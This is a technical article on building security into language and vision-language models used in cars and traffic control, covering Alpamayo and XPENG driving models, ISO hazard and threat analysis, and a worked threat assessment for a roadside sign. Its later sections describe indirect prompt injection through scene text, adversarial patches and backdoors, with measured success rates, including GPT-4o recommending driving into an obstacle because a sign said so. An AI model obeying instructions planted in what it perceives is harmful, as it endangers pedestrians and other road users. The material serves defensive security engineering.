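# Security-by-design for language models in safety-critical transport systems

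## Language models in vehicles and traffic control

An intelligent transportation system (ITS) consists of the vehicles, roadside equipment and control centres that use computing and communication to manage road traffic. Since about 2023, carmakers and researchers have been adding language models to these systems. Some talk to passengers, others interpret road scenes or plan a car's path, and others analyse traffic for signal operators. A wrong answer wastes someone's time in most office uses, but in a vehicle it can become a steering or braking command. Anyone who can influence the model's answers can therefore influence how such a vehicle steers or brakes.

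Security-by-design means building protection against deliberate attack into a system's requirements and architecture rather than adding it after release. In their 2023 guidance on secure-by-design software, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partner agencies apply the term to products built with reasonable protection against malicious actors gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. Under the guidance, makers should first assess the threats and then include protections in the product's blueprint. A car that drives by camera does not fit this definition perfectly, because an attacker can target it with a printed sign beside the road without gaining access to any device, data or infrastructure.

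A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to produce text, including plans, commands and code. It processes text as tokens, which are small fragments represented as numbers, and generates its output one token at a time, based on all the tokens before. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. It usually joins a vision encoder, which converts images into numbers, to an LLM, as Karim, Shi and colleagues explain in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025). A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs actions, such as the path a car should follow. Developers can also turn an LLM into an agent by letting it call other software, such as a traffic simulator or a database, and use the results in its next step.

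### From the camera to the brakes

Conventional driving software works in stages. Perception software finds the lanes and the other road users, prediction software estimates where they will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns that path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. Engineers define what passes between the stages and can inspect it. End-to-end systems replace most of this chain with one jointly trained network.

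*Alpamayo-R1* (Cao, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) for driving, built at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Encoders convert camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens. These tokens, along with any user commands and navigation instructions, enter a vision-language model as a single sequence. The model first generates a short piece of reasoning, for example that the car should yield at an all-way stop because two other vehicles are already in the intersection. A separate decoder then produces a path of 64 points, spaced a tenth of a second apart, and a controller follows it.

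At each step *i*, the decoder outputs an acceleration *aᵢ* and a curvature *κᵢ*. A simple motion model then computes the points from these values in steps of Δt = 0.1 seconds. Speed *v* changes by *aᵢ*Δt, heading by *κᵢv*Δt, and position by *v*Δt in the direction of the heading. This keeps the path close to something a car can physically drive, but the equations do not account for whether the road along it is empty.

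Cao and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres in that time. On a workstation graphics card, they measured 99 milliseconds from input to path, including 70 for the reasoning text. Without the text, the same pipeline took 29 milliseconds. Any security check that runs before the path reaches the controller has to fit within the same 100 milliseconds.

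The argument for accepting that drawback is that reasoning may help in rare situations, which have few examples in driving data. On difficult recorded scenes, the reasoning model's best predicted path deviated from the human driver's by 0.868 metres on average, against 0.994 for a model that Cao and colleagues trained to output paths only. In 75 simulated scenarios, the reasoning model left the road in 11% of cases, against 17% for the path-only model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the error margins are two to three percentage points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The simulation was also limited because the other vehicles and pedestrians replayed recorded movements and could not react to the car.

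The reasoning text may help people check the model's decisions, but it should be read with some caution. When Cao and colleagues trained a model only to improve its reasoning, another model's grade for the text rose from 3.1 to 4.5, while the score for agreement between text and driving fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised agreement to 0.85. Developers can therefore bring explanation and action closer together, but a fluent explanation alone is weak evidence of why the car moved as it did.

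### Who watches the road

The consequences of a bad path depend on whether a person is supervising. The engineering standards body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who responds if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
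| 2 | Steering and speed together | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | All driving, under set conditions | System | Driver, after a request to take over |
| 4 | All driving, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | All driving, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Manufacturers also advertise "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", which are commercial labels for Level 2 systems with more functions, such as driving through a city from one address to another. The driver's duty stays the same. Lautier (2026), in *Nvidia et Mercedes s'associent pour la conduite autonome avec la nouvelle CLA*, notes that drivers using the Mercedes system discussed below must keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive.

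The important division for security is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the human driver is the last defence against attacks as well as faults, which helps only if the driver notices in time. At Level 4, the vehicle itself must detect that its normal driving function is no longer reliable and carry out a fallback manoeuvre, such as slowing and stopping in a safe place.

### Four roles for a language model

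A cabin assistant is furthest from the actuators. It answers passengers' questions and can explain what the car is doing. A manipulated assistant can mislead or distract passengers, or leak what they have told it, but it cannot steer the car as long as its output goes only to the screen and loudspeaker. This condition is easily broken, for example by letting passengers request a different route or a gentler driving style through the assistant, because its output then affects how the car drives.

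When a language model advises a planner, it proposes a high-level action, such as yielding or changing lanes, and separate software works out the path. NVIDIA calls these proposals meta-actions. The planner can reject a lane change into an occupied lane, so an attacker has to find bad advice that the planner will accept, which may well include a needless stop.

A model that produces the driving path has more direct influence on the vehicle, because only the controller and any checks the designers have added stand between the model's trajectory and the wheels.

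In traffic management, a language model either advises an operator or controls equipment such as signals. Although it does not control vehicles directly, its errors can affect every vehicle at a junction or across a district, including those with no language model on board.

The same network can fill several of these roles. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on its Alpamayo family of driving models, lists uses including answering passengers' questions, supplying meta-actions to a classical planner and generating paths directly. The role therefore depends on where designers connect the network's output, so they can choose and restrict that role before release.

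### What is on the road

Mercedes-Benz is the first carmaker to bring NVIDIA's DRIVE AV driving software to market, in the CLA. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end AI stack does the core driving while a classical safety stack runs in parallel. The CLA's MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO is a Level 2 system that assists the driver from start to destination, including on city streets.

The system is less widely available than the announcements suggest. In January 2026 NVIDIA expected a US launch by the end of the year, but Mercedes-Benz's product page *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, updated in November 2026, now gives the first half of 2027 for both the United States and Germany. Customers in China already have a system with the same name, which Mercedes-Benz developed with Momenta rather than NVIDIA. NVIDIA says the CLA, which earned a top Euro NCAP safety award, is built with DRIVE AV, but the city-driving function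 is not yet available in the United States or Germany.

Reports also conflict on whether the CLA carries Alpamayo, whose first released model has 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced at the CES trade show that Mercedes-Benz "with Alpamayo" would be on the road in the first quarter of 2026. *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars will debut* (Kundu, 2026) likewise names the CLA as the first passenger car to feature it. *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (Response.jp, 2026) describes a 40-minute ride that journalists took near San Jose in March, in a CLA that their hosts presented as an Alpamayo car.

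NVIDIA's written statements, however, suggest that Alpamayo itself does not run in the car. Its press release from the day of Huang's announcement, NVIDIA (2026), presents the Alpamayo models as teachers for other models, "rather than running directly in-vehicle". A teacher is a large model whose outputs developers use to train a smaller one, a process called distillation. In its August fact sheet, NVIDIA lists "Alpamayo runs in the vehicle" among common errors and names Mercedes-Benz as a DRIVE partner but not as an Alpamayo partner. It expects the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. The hardware is consistent with these statements. NVIDIA asks for a graphics processor with at least 24 gigabytes of memory to run the 10-billion-parameter model and tested it on a data-centre chip, while the demonstration CLA had a single Orin, an older automotive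 chip.

The written statements deserve more weight than a keynote remark, and they show that the 10-billion-parameter model is used to train smaller ones, not to drive production cars. Huang and the demonstration staff probably used "Alpamayo" to mean the whole programme. However, Cao and colleagues did use Alpamayo-R1 to drive a research test car through city streets.

NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), published on 10 November, introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a two-billion-parameter vision-language-action (VLA) model for use inside the vehicle. It runs on Thor, the successor to Orin, and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to produce a path from a camera image. To save time, it generates reasoning text only when the situation calls for it, so a monitor that relied on that text would have no input during routine driving. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA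 Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) reports that the two companies extended their partnership in October to future systems up to Level 4, with Alpamayo as part of the software.

The Chinese carmaker XPENG offers the clearer example of a VLA in customers' cars. It launched VLA 2.0 in March 2026 and updated it over the air in August, according to MarketBeat's machine-written summary of the company's AI Day. A distilled version for cars with two Orin chips was due to follow from December. On 25 November, XPENG (2026) announced VLA 3.0, a three-layer architecture with VLA 2.0 as the middle layer. A slower layer uses vision and language to interpret objectives and plan tasks. VLA 2.0 translates the scene into actions in real time, and a very fast layer coordinates the vehicle's hardware and feeds back its physical state. In the terms used above, the slow layer advises and the middle layer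 produces the driving actions.

XPENG describes the function in its customers' cars as assisted driving, so the driver must still watch the road. Its robotaxi programme has begun driverless Level 4 tests with passengers, and the company planned demonstration operations in selected areas by the end of 2026. XPENG also reports that accident claims in China have fallen by 13.93% since it rolled out VLA 2.0. Without the mileage or a comparison group, that figure cannot establish that the model caused the drop, and it does not measure resistance to attack.

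The announcement also includes a smaller feature, scheduled for December 2026, that uses the model's analysis of the road to adjust how strongly the car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator. This matters for security because the model's output affects the car's speed even while a person is driving, so switching off automated driving would not necessarily stop the model from influencing the car.

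Traffic control is at an earlier stage. Karim and colleagues describe LA-Light, in which an LLM calls perception and decision tools to control signals, and ChatSUMO, which connects an LLM to a traffic simulator. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 research systems released up to August 2026, including some for automated driving. In the 14 most capable, feedback from traffic changed the model's later decisions. Researchers had tested 13 of these only in simulation and one under controlled real-world conditions, and none of the 14 had reached sustained routine use. None of the 42 systems came with substantive evidence on robustness and failures.

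A review of published studies can miss products whose makers publish little, so a city may already run such a system. On the review's evidence, though, signal control by a language model and automated incident response should both count as research for now. Sabir and colleagues see the best support for more modest uses, such as interpreting reports, explaining results and coordinating specialist tools. They would leave low-level control, safety fallback and final authority to independently verifiable systems or accountable people.

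### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm from faults, such as a broken camera, and from the limits of a system that is working as intended, such as a model that fails to recognise an overturned lorry. Security concerns harm from an adversary, who looks for the conditions under which the system fails and then creates them.

A safety calculation that is correct for accidents can be useless against an attack. Suppose that each of two cameras, with its own software, misses an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both cameras fail together once in 100 million encounters, and a safety engineer may reasonably accept that rate. But an attacker who finds a printed pattern that fools both cameras can make them fail together wherever the pattern hangs.

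Safety measures can create security vulnerabilities. A runtime monitor, for example, is a simpler component that checks a model's outputs during operation and can block or replace them. If the car stops whenever the monitor flags an output, anyone who can trigger the monitor can stop the car, possibly in a tunnel or along with many others. Security measures can also make driving less safe. Checking the signature on a hazard warning takes time that the driver may need for braking, and a car that cuts off part of its internal network after a suspected intrusion may lose sensor data that it needs to stop safely. An urgent security update can also change driving behaviour that the manufacturer had already tested. Teams that handle safety and security separately will tend to find these conflicts late.

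### Instructions and data in one channel

Ordinary vehicle software is built to keep commands separate from measurements. A message on the car's internal network has an identifier and fixed fields, and the receiving program treats the speed field as a number. A false number can cause serious damage, but the program cannot interpret it as a command to change lanes. Engineers can also list the permitted values and test the limits.

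A language model has no built-in partition between instructions and sensor data. In Alpamayo-R1, camera images, the car's motion history, user commands and navigation text all become tokens in one sequence. The order is fixed, so developers know which tokens came from a camera. Inside the network, however, only training leads the model to treat a navigation token as an instruction and a camera token as evidence. An attacker can search for inputs that break this learned tendency.

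Developers also cannot train a driving model to ignore all words in the scene, because legitimate instructions and an attacker's text reach it through the same camera. The CLA in the San Jose demonstration read the word "STOP" painted on the road, according to Response.jp, and had to act on it.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads, such as a sign or an incident report, so that the model treats them as commands. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, with or without words, designed to make a vision model err. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained a model to show when a chosen trigger appears, so the model can pass every test without the trigger.

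Researchers usually measure the strength of an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wants. The rate means little without knowing what counts as an attempt. A patch that changes a model's answer on nine out of ten still images may have no effect on a car's motion, because the next frames show the patch from a different distance and angle, and the model may recover before the controller has responded much to the wrong answer.

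## Analysing hazards and threats before the design is fixed

A design team can easily change a language model's role while the architecture is still being planned. Once a supplier has built a planner around the model's output, moving the model back to an advisory role means redoing the planner and most of its tests. Engineers therefore analyse the risks at the concept stage and repeat the analysis when the design or the known attacks change. For road vehicles, they mainly use ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for hazards caused by a system's limitations when nothing has failed, and ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks.

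### Faults, limitations and attacks

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. In its hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), summarised in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), engineers identify hazards at the level of the whole vehicle and set a safety goal for each. They rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone (severity, S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (exposure, E0 to E4) and how hard the harm would be for the people involved to avoid (controllability, C0 to C3). The combined ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, which determines how rigorous the development must be. The mildest combinations need only ordinary quality management.

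One hazard for a Level 4 car in a city is that it drives onto a pedestrian crossing while someone is on it. The collision could kill the pedestrian (S3), crossings come up on almost every trip (E4), and there is no driver to brake (C3). These ratings give ASIL D, and the safety goal is that the car must not enter an occupied crossing. For a Level 2 car, a team might argue that an attentive driver would usually brake in time (C2), which gives ASIL C.

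A language model fits this scheme badly, because it can misread a scene while running exactly as its developers built it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the insufficiencies of AI components as poorly covered by ISO 26262 but explicitly within the scope of ISO 21448. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with gaps in the specification and limits in technical performance. These weaknesses do harm only in particular circumstances, which the standard calls "triggering conditions", a term explained in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). For a VLM, one might be a shop sign reading "GO" behind a crossing.

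Under ISO 21448, teams sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the work as finding hazards in the unknown and unsafe area, then mitigating them to move them into the known and safe area.

The boundary between the two safety standards is unclear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems by root cause, but a sensor that drifts out of calibration with age may fall under either standard. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the extra work of keeping two sets of documents consistent. It also finds ISO 21448 vague on how to derive a performance figure for one component from a risk target for a whole vehicle at Level 3 or above. A team would need that figure to decide how often a VLM may misread a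 crossing.

Deliberate attacks fall under ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), better known as ISO/SAE 21434. It uses a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), and type-approval rules in many countries require a risk assessment of this kind. ISO 21448 expressly excludes cybersecurity threats. It therefore covers the shop sign, but an identical sign put up by an attacker falls under ISO/SAE 21434, even though the car does the same thing in both cases. If separate groups handle the two standards, each may assume that the other has dealt with signs.

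It seems better to keep a single list of hazards and record both accidental and deliberate causes under each. Safety and security analysis methods allow this. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) notes that safety damage in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) corresponds to the ISO 26262 rating scheme. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) applies the ISO 21448 idea of performance limits to sensors under attack.

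However, the conclusions of a HARA do not apply to attacks. Exposure describes how often a dangerous situation arises by itself, so it means little when an attacker chooses the situation. A high ASIL also does not guarantee resistance to attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) cites microcontrollers certified to ASIL D that researchers disrupted by deliberately injecting faults.

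### A roadside sign, step by step

Suppose the Level 4 car has a VLM that advises a conventional planner, for example to yield or proceed, and an attacker attempts an indirect prompt injection with a printed sign.

The team first defines the item, which is ISO's term for the components that together implement one function at vehicle level. Here the item consists of the cameras, the VLM, the planner and the controller that commands the motor and brakes. The road is outside the item's boundary, but images of it enter through the cameras. Back-end servers are outside the scope of the standard, so a control centre that sends the car a detour needs a separate analysis.

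The team next lists the assets, which are things of value with a property worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. A team that lists only devices and data will miss the threat from the sign in every later step, because the sign tampers with neither. The team therefore has to list the driving decision itself as an asset, with integrity as the property to protect.

The team then describes damage scenarios, meaning harm to road users. In one, the car enters an occupied crossing and hits a pedestrian. In another, it stops for no reason in moving traffic and the vehicle behind hits it. The threat scenario behind both is that text in the camera's view makes the VLM propose an action the scene does not call for.

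Analysts rate each damage scenario's impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Hitting the pedestrian is rated severe, while a rear-end collision at city speed might be rated major.

The attack path lists what the attacker has to do:

- obtain the car's model, or a close relative of it;
- search for wording and a layout that change the model's proposal in photographs of the crossing;
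- print the sign and mount it where the camera will see it;
- wait for a car whose planner accepts the bad proposal.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) assumes a similar attacker, who queries the model and prints a sign but never touches the vehicle. But this attacker knows the model's task and its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developers).

### Scoring feasibility

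Feasibility is how easy the attack path is to carry out. The standard does not prescribe a method for rating it, but gives three examples in an annex. The most detailed one adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the item, window of opportunity and equipment the attack requires, so a higher total means a harder attack. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) cautions that judging a whole tree of possible attacks at once is often unreliable, and scores each attack method separately.

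A team should check which scale it is using, because several exist. Breier and Hou give the same point values for ISO/SAE 21434 as *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023). *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) works from the more general standard ISO/IEC 18045 and gives 10 points instead of 17 for an attack that takes up to six months. The table below uses the ISO/SAE 21434 values. The scores in its last three columns are illustrative judgements and have not been measured on a real car.

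| Factor | Scale | Closed model, new attack | Public model, new attack | Copy of a working sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
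| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | 31 | 11 | 1 |
| Feasibility | | Very low | High | High |
| Risk, pedestrian hit (severe) | 1 to 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Risk, needless stop (major) | 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With a closed model, the attacker has to test signs on a real car with recording equipment, perhaps for months. If the model is public, the attacker can search for a working sign on a rented computer, which avoids most of that work and removes 13 points for time, 3 for knowledge and 4 for equipment. In either case, the sign costs almost nothing and anyone can get to the roadside. Copying a working sign from a photograph takes no skill.

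The risk values come from the standard's example matrix, as Unger and colleagues reproduce it. For a severe impact, the value rises from 2 when attack feasibility is very low to 5 when it is high. For a major impact, it rises from 1 to 4. Where several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the risk value is based on the feasibility of the easiest one.

Small changes in judgement can change the feasibility rating. If the attacker also needs a system prompt that the manufacturer restricts, the public-model attack scores 14 and feasibility drops to medium. If six months is given 10 points, the closed-model attack scores 24 and feasibility rises to low. A team should not rely much on secrecy. Breier and Hou note that side channels, such as a chip's power consumption, can expose a model's parameters, and that the effort an attack requires falls abruptly once someone publishes it. For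 a system that will stay on the road for a decade or more, the column for copied signs seems the prudent one to plan for.

The choice of method matters even more than the scores. The simplest method in the annex looks only at the attacker's access route and rates network access high, adjacent medium, local low and physical very low. Another borrows its formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scale for software flaws:

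*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

*V* stands for the access route, *C* for the attack's complexity, *P* for the privileges required and *U* for the user's involvement. For physical access, *V* is 0.20, and the product of the other three factors is at most 0.556. *E* therefore cannot exceed 0.91, and any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou conclude that both methods rate every attack requiring physical access as very low, no matter how weak the target is.

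A roadside sign does not fit these categories well, because the attacker has to be at the location but never touches the car. For the pedestrian scenario, classifying the attack as physical gives a risk value of 2, classifying it as adjacent gives 4, and the point scale with a public model gives 5. For the needless stop, the physical category gives a risk value of 1. At that value, ISO permits a team to omit the standard's later requirements on concept, development and validation, so an unsuitable category could leave this scenario without further security work.

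### From a risk value to requirements

A team can avoid a risk by removing its source, reduce it, share it through contracts or insurance, or retain it and record why. Avoiding it here would mean taking the VLM out of decisions at crossings, which deserves serious thought. Insurance does nothing for the pedestrian, and a risk value of 5 is hard to justify retaining. Suppose the team decides to reduce the risk. Its cybersecurity goal is then that text in the camera's view must not make the car enter an occupied crossing or brake dangerously. Four requirements could follow, again with illustrative thresholds:

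1. With the VLM's output fixed at "proceed", the car still stops before every occupied crossing in a closed-loop test, in which its actions change what it sees next.
2. Unless the map or a second sensor confirms a reason to stop, text alone never makes the car brake harder than 3 m/s² or stand in a moving lane for more than ten seconds.
3. Testers with full access to the VLM and a month to prepare do not once turn a correct "yield" into "proceed" in 300 trials, at crossings they did not use in their preparation.
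4. When the planner overrules the VLM at a crossing, the car saves the images and the proposal, and the manufacturer receives them within 24 hours.

Fixing the output at "proceed" gives the strongest evidence, because the result does not depend on which sign an attacker invents. It requires a way to detect pedestrians without the VLM. The 300 trials support a weaker claim. If the trials are independent, no successes in 300 puts the true success rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This bound applies only to the kinds of sign the testers tried, and a better search method could find signs that succeed more often.

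Once the team has chosen its measures, it rates the attack again. With a separate pedestrian detector in place, the attacker must fool both systems at the same crossing, which should take more time and expertise. The team needs evidence for the new score too, because a single pattern might fool both systems.

### Where the methods strain

Engineers can list the ways a wheel-speed sensor fails. It can stop sending data, stick at one value or report late, and field data show roughly how often each happens. No such list exists for an LLM or a VLM, which can misread a word, reason badly from a correct reading or follow instructions from the wrong text. A retrained version may also fail in new ways.

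One way round this is to analyse the model's interface instead of its internals. If the planner accepts only a handful of proposals, the team can work out the consequences of each one being wrong, missing, late or unstable. That is enough for a HARA, which starts from vehicle-level hazards anyway. The analysis is harder for a model that outputs a path, because a path can be wrong in far more ways. The list of consequences also does not show how often each will occur. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* makes the related point that machine learning needs quantitative requirements in addition to the qualitative instruments in ISO 26262.

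A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible five-word signs, even without varying the font, colour or position. Checking a million a second would take about three million years. A team can find unsafe signs and protect against them, as ISO 21448 intends, but it has no way of knowing how many remain. This is a good reason to prefer requirements that hold regardless of the input.

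A risk value also does not show how many vehicles share a flaw. If a hardware fault occurs once in 100 million driving hours, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day will have the fault about once every 1,000 days. A weakness in the cars' common model is present in all 100,000 at once, and a photograph of a sign that exploits it can reach every city within hours. But the analysis is done from the perspective of a single item, and the risk scale stops at 5 whether the sign endangers one car or the whole fleet. Breier and Hou note that the standard lets organisations add impact categories for their own assets, so a manufacturer could add one for fleet-wide loss of service.

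Breier and Hou cite two older criticisms of the point scale. Industry analysts found that their colleagues understood "window of opportunity" very differently, and a study of machine-learning models in automated driving concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort. Smart-card certifiers rate the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction, but it would be sensible to adopt it for models that a whole fleet shares. The separate columns for new and copied signs above are a simple version of it.

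The second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will not settle these questions soon. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The plans include more guidance and at least two worked examples, but the scope will not change, so systems outside the vehicle will stay excluded.

### Language models as analysts

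These analyses take experts a long time, so researchers are trying to hand part of the work to LLMs. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a workflow based on event chains. An event chain lists what the software does in order, for example sensing, detecting a pedestrian, deciding and braking.

The workflow starts from catalogues of the signals and network messages that the vehicle uses. A retrieval program picks the entries relevant to the code under review, since a full catalogue would be too long for the LLM to process. The LLM lists the signals and messages in the code, and a validator checks that they exist and have permitted values. The LLM then writes the event chain as a text-based diagram. Conventional software converts the diagram and checks it against ordering rules, such as the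 rule that braking must come after detection. If the diagram breaks a rule, a person or the LLM corrects the code and the check runs again. Code that passes goes on to a simulator or test bench.

Petrovic and colleagues demonstrated this on an emergency-braking function with three planted faults. In the first version, the car accelerated when it detected a pedestrian. In the second, it waited for a lidar detection although it had only a camera. In the third, it braked before detecting anyone. Over ten runs per fault, GPT-5 produced a correct chain that exposed the fault in 90%, 90% and 100% of runs. Llama 3.3, a model that companies can run on their own computers, did so in 70%, 80% and 80%. With so few runs, a result of nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%.

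The demonstration shows that an LLM can often turn a short program into a diagram that other software can check. It does not validate a HARA or a TARA, because the workflow produced no ratings of severity, exposure, impact or feasibility. The rules already described the planted faults, so the test did not show whether the workflow can find hazards nobody had thought of. All three programs were faulty, so the test could not measure the rate of false alarms. Petrovic and colleagues did not evaluate the retrieval program or give measured results for a companion workflow that checks the security of a vehicle's network layout.

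The ordering rules would not catch the roadside sign either, because a car that obeys the sign still senses, decides and acts in the right order, even though what it decides is wrong.

*A Large Language Model-Supported Threat Modeling Framework for Transportation Cyber-Physical Systems* (Salek, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that uses LLMs to match transport applications to a public database of known attack techniques. Experts judged 73% of the matches correct. The output may be useful as a first draft of a threat analysis, but more than a quarter of the matches were wrong, and the 73% figure does not account for threats the framework missed. Because the framework draws on known techniques, it is also likely to be weakest on new ones.

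When an LLM analyses a system that itself contains a language model, the two models may share blind spots. Suppose the system's VLM mishandles 5% of the types of situation it meets, and the LLM analyst overlooks 10% of hazards. If these errors are independent, 0.5% of situation types are both dangerous and overlooked. If the analyst overlooks every type of situation that the VLM mishandles, the share is 5%, ten times as high. Models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes. For example, if the VLM wrongly obeys a sign, the analyst may also fail to list such signs as a threat.

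This argument is based on how the models are made, and Petrovic and colleagues did not test it. The problem could still occur in their workflow, because an LLM may write the event chain, the rules and the corrections. An analyst model also reads code and documents from suppliers, so an indirect prompt injection in them could make it omit a threat.

As a precaution, experts can list hazards themselves before they see the LLM's draft, so that the draft adds to their thinking instead of steering it. People should write the criteria code must meet to pass. Using a different model family for the analysis may help somewhat, although two families can share training data. ISO already requires organisations to manage any tool that can influence an item's cybersecurity, which includes an LLM that drafts the threat analysis.

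## Attacks on what the model perceives, and defences at the input

The feasibility scores for the roadside sign were judgements, but several research groups have measured how often such attacks work, mostly on photographs and in simulators. They tested text placed in the scene, printed patterns, and false data about other vehicles' movements. All of these reach the model while the car is in use, unlike backdoors, which an attacker plants during training.

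### Text in the scene

In the CHAI attack, Burbano and colleagues put ordinary readable text where a vehicle's camera will see it. The attacker described earlier has black-box access, which means they can query the model and see its answers but not its weights, architecture or training data. They also know its system prompt, which Burbano and colleagues consider realistic because such prompts often appear in product documentation or leak.

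For driving, Burbano and colleagues used DriveLM, a research design that asks a VLM a series of questions about six camera images. The model first answers questions about what is around the car, then about what other road users will do, and these answers lead to an action such as braking or turning. Text on a sign feeds into the same chain of answers as pedestrians do. The researchers digitally added signs to street photographs in which a wrong action could cause a collision. They counted an attack as successful whenever the model chose the action the attacker wanted.

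The attack succeeded in 81.8% of cases against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The success rate was 81.9% on photographs not used to design the signs, compared with 2.1% when no sign was present, so the signs did not depend on particular pictures. The open model InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's answer for 51% of the new photographs with a sign and 33% without one. The error margins of about 15 points overlap, so the driving result is weak evidence that the signs affected this model.

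Burbano and colleagues also tested printed signs against a small robotic vehicle. A second vehicle blocked its path, so the correct answer was to stop. GPT-4o recommended driving on in 88% of cases with a sign on the obstacle, 93% with a sign beside the path, and 4% with no sign. For InternVL2.5, the figures were 54%, 42% and 17%. These are again rates of wrong answers to photographs, here taken by the robot's camera in varying light. The only closed-loop test used a simulated drone, which always chose the safer of two roofs when there was no sign but landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs with a sign.

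In one robot test, GPT-4o described the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but recommended moving forward because of the sign. Better object recognition alone would not have helped, because the model gave the sign's text more weight than the danger it had already recognised.

In every task, the wording of a sign affected success more than its appearance did, and signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. A filter that looks for strange visual patterns or English commands would therefore miss many of these attacks. Signs can also work away from the place they were designed for. In the drone task, signs tuned to a single view succeeded in 84% of cases in that view and 48% elsewhere, while signs designed for many views succeeded in 73% of cases in those views and 71% elsewhere. This supports the earlier decision to rate a copied sign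 as a separate, easier attack.

Burbano and colleagues tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, and did not test a production car or a VLM trained specifically for driving. The 81.8% rate therefore does not measure the danger to any car on sale, but it does show that a capable VLM can follow instructions in untrusted text. The direct defences are to stop scene text from acting as an instruction and to restrict which signs reach the model.

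### Printed patterns

To create an adversarial patch, an attacker searches for a pattern that shifts the vision encoder's output enough to make the language part of the model give the wrong answer.

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tests Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three research models that drive by camera. The attacker has black-box access and can place patches only on existing advertising panels. Designing a patch took about 6,000 queries, which at one second per query is less than two hours, far below the month assumed earlier for attacking a public model. A patch for real streets would also need printing and testing.

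The experiments ran in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scene, the car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walks across, and a one-square-metre patch hangs on a bus shelter. In the other, the car drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning towards the barrier. Fernandez and colleagues sampled the model's recommendation every half second and measured the share of frames in which it recommended the unsafe action. Across both scenes, this share was 73.5% to 76.0% with a patch and 3.8% to 6.3% without one.

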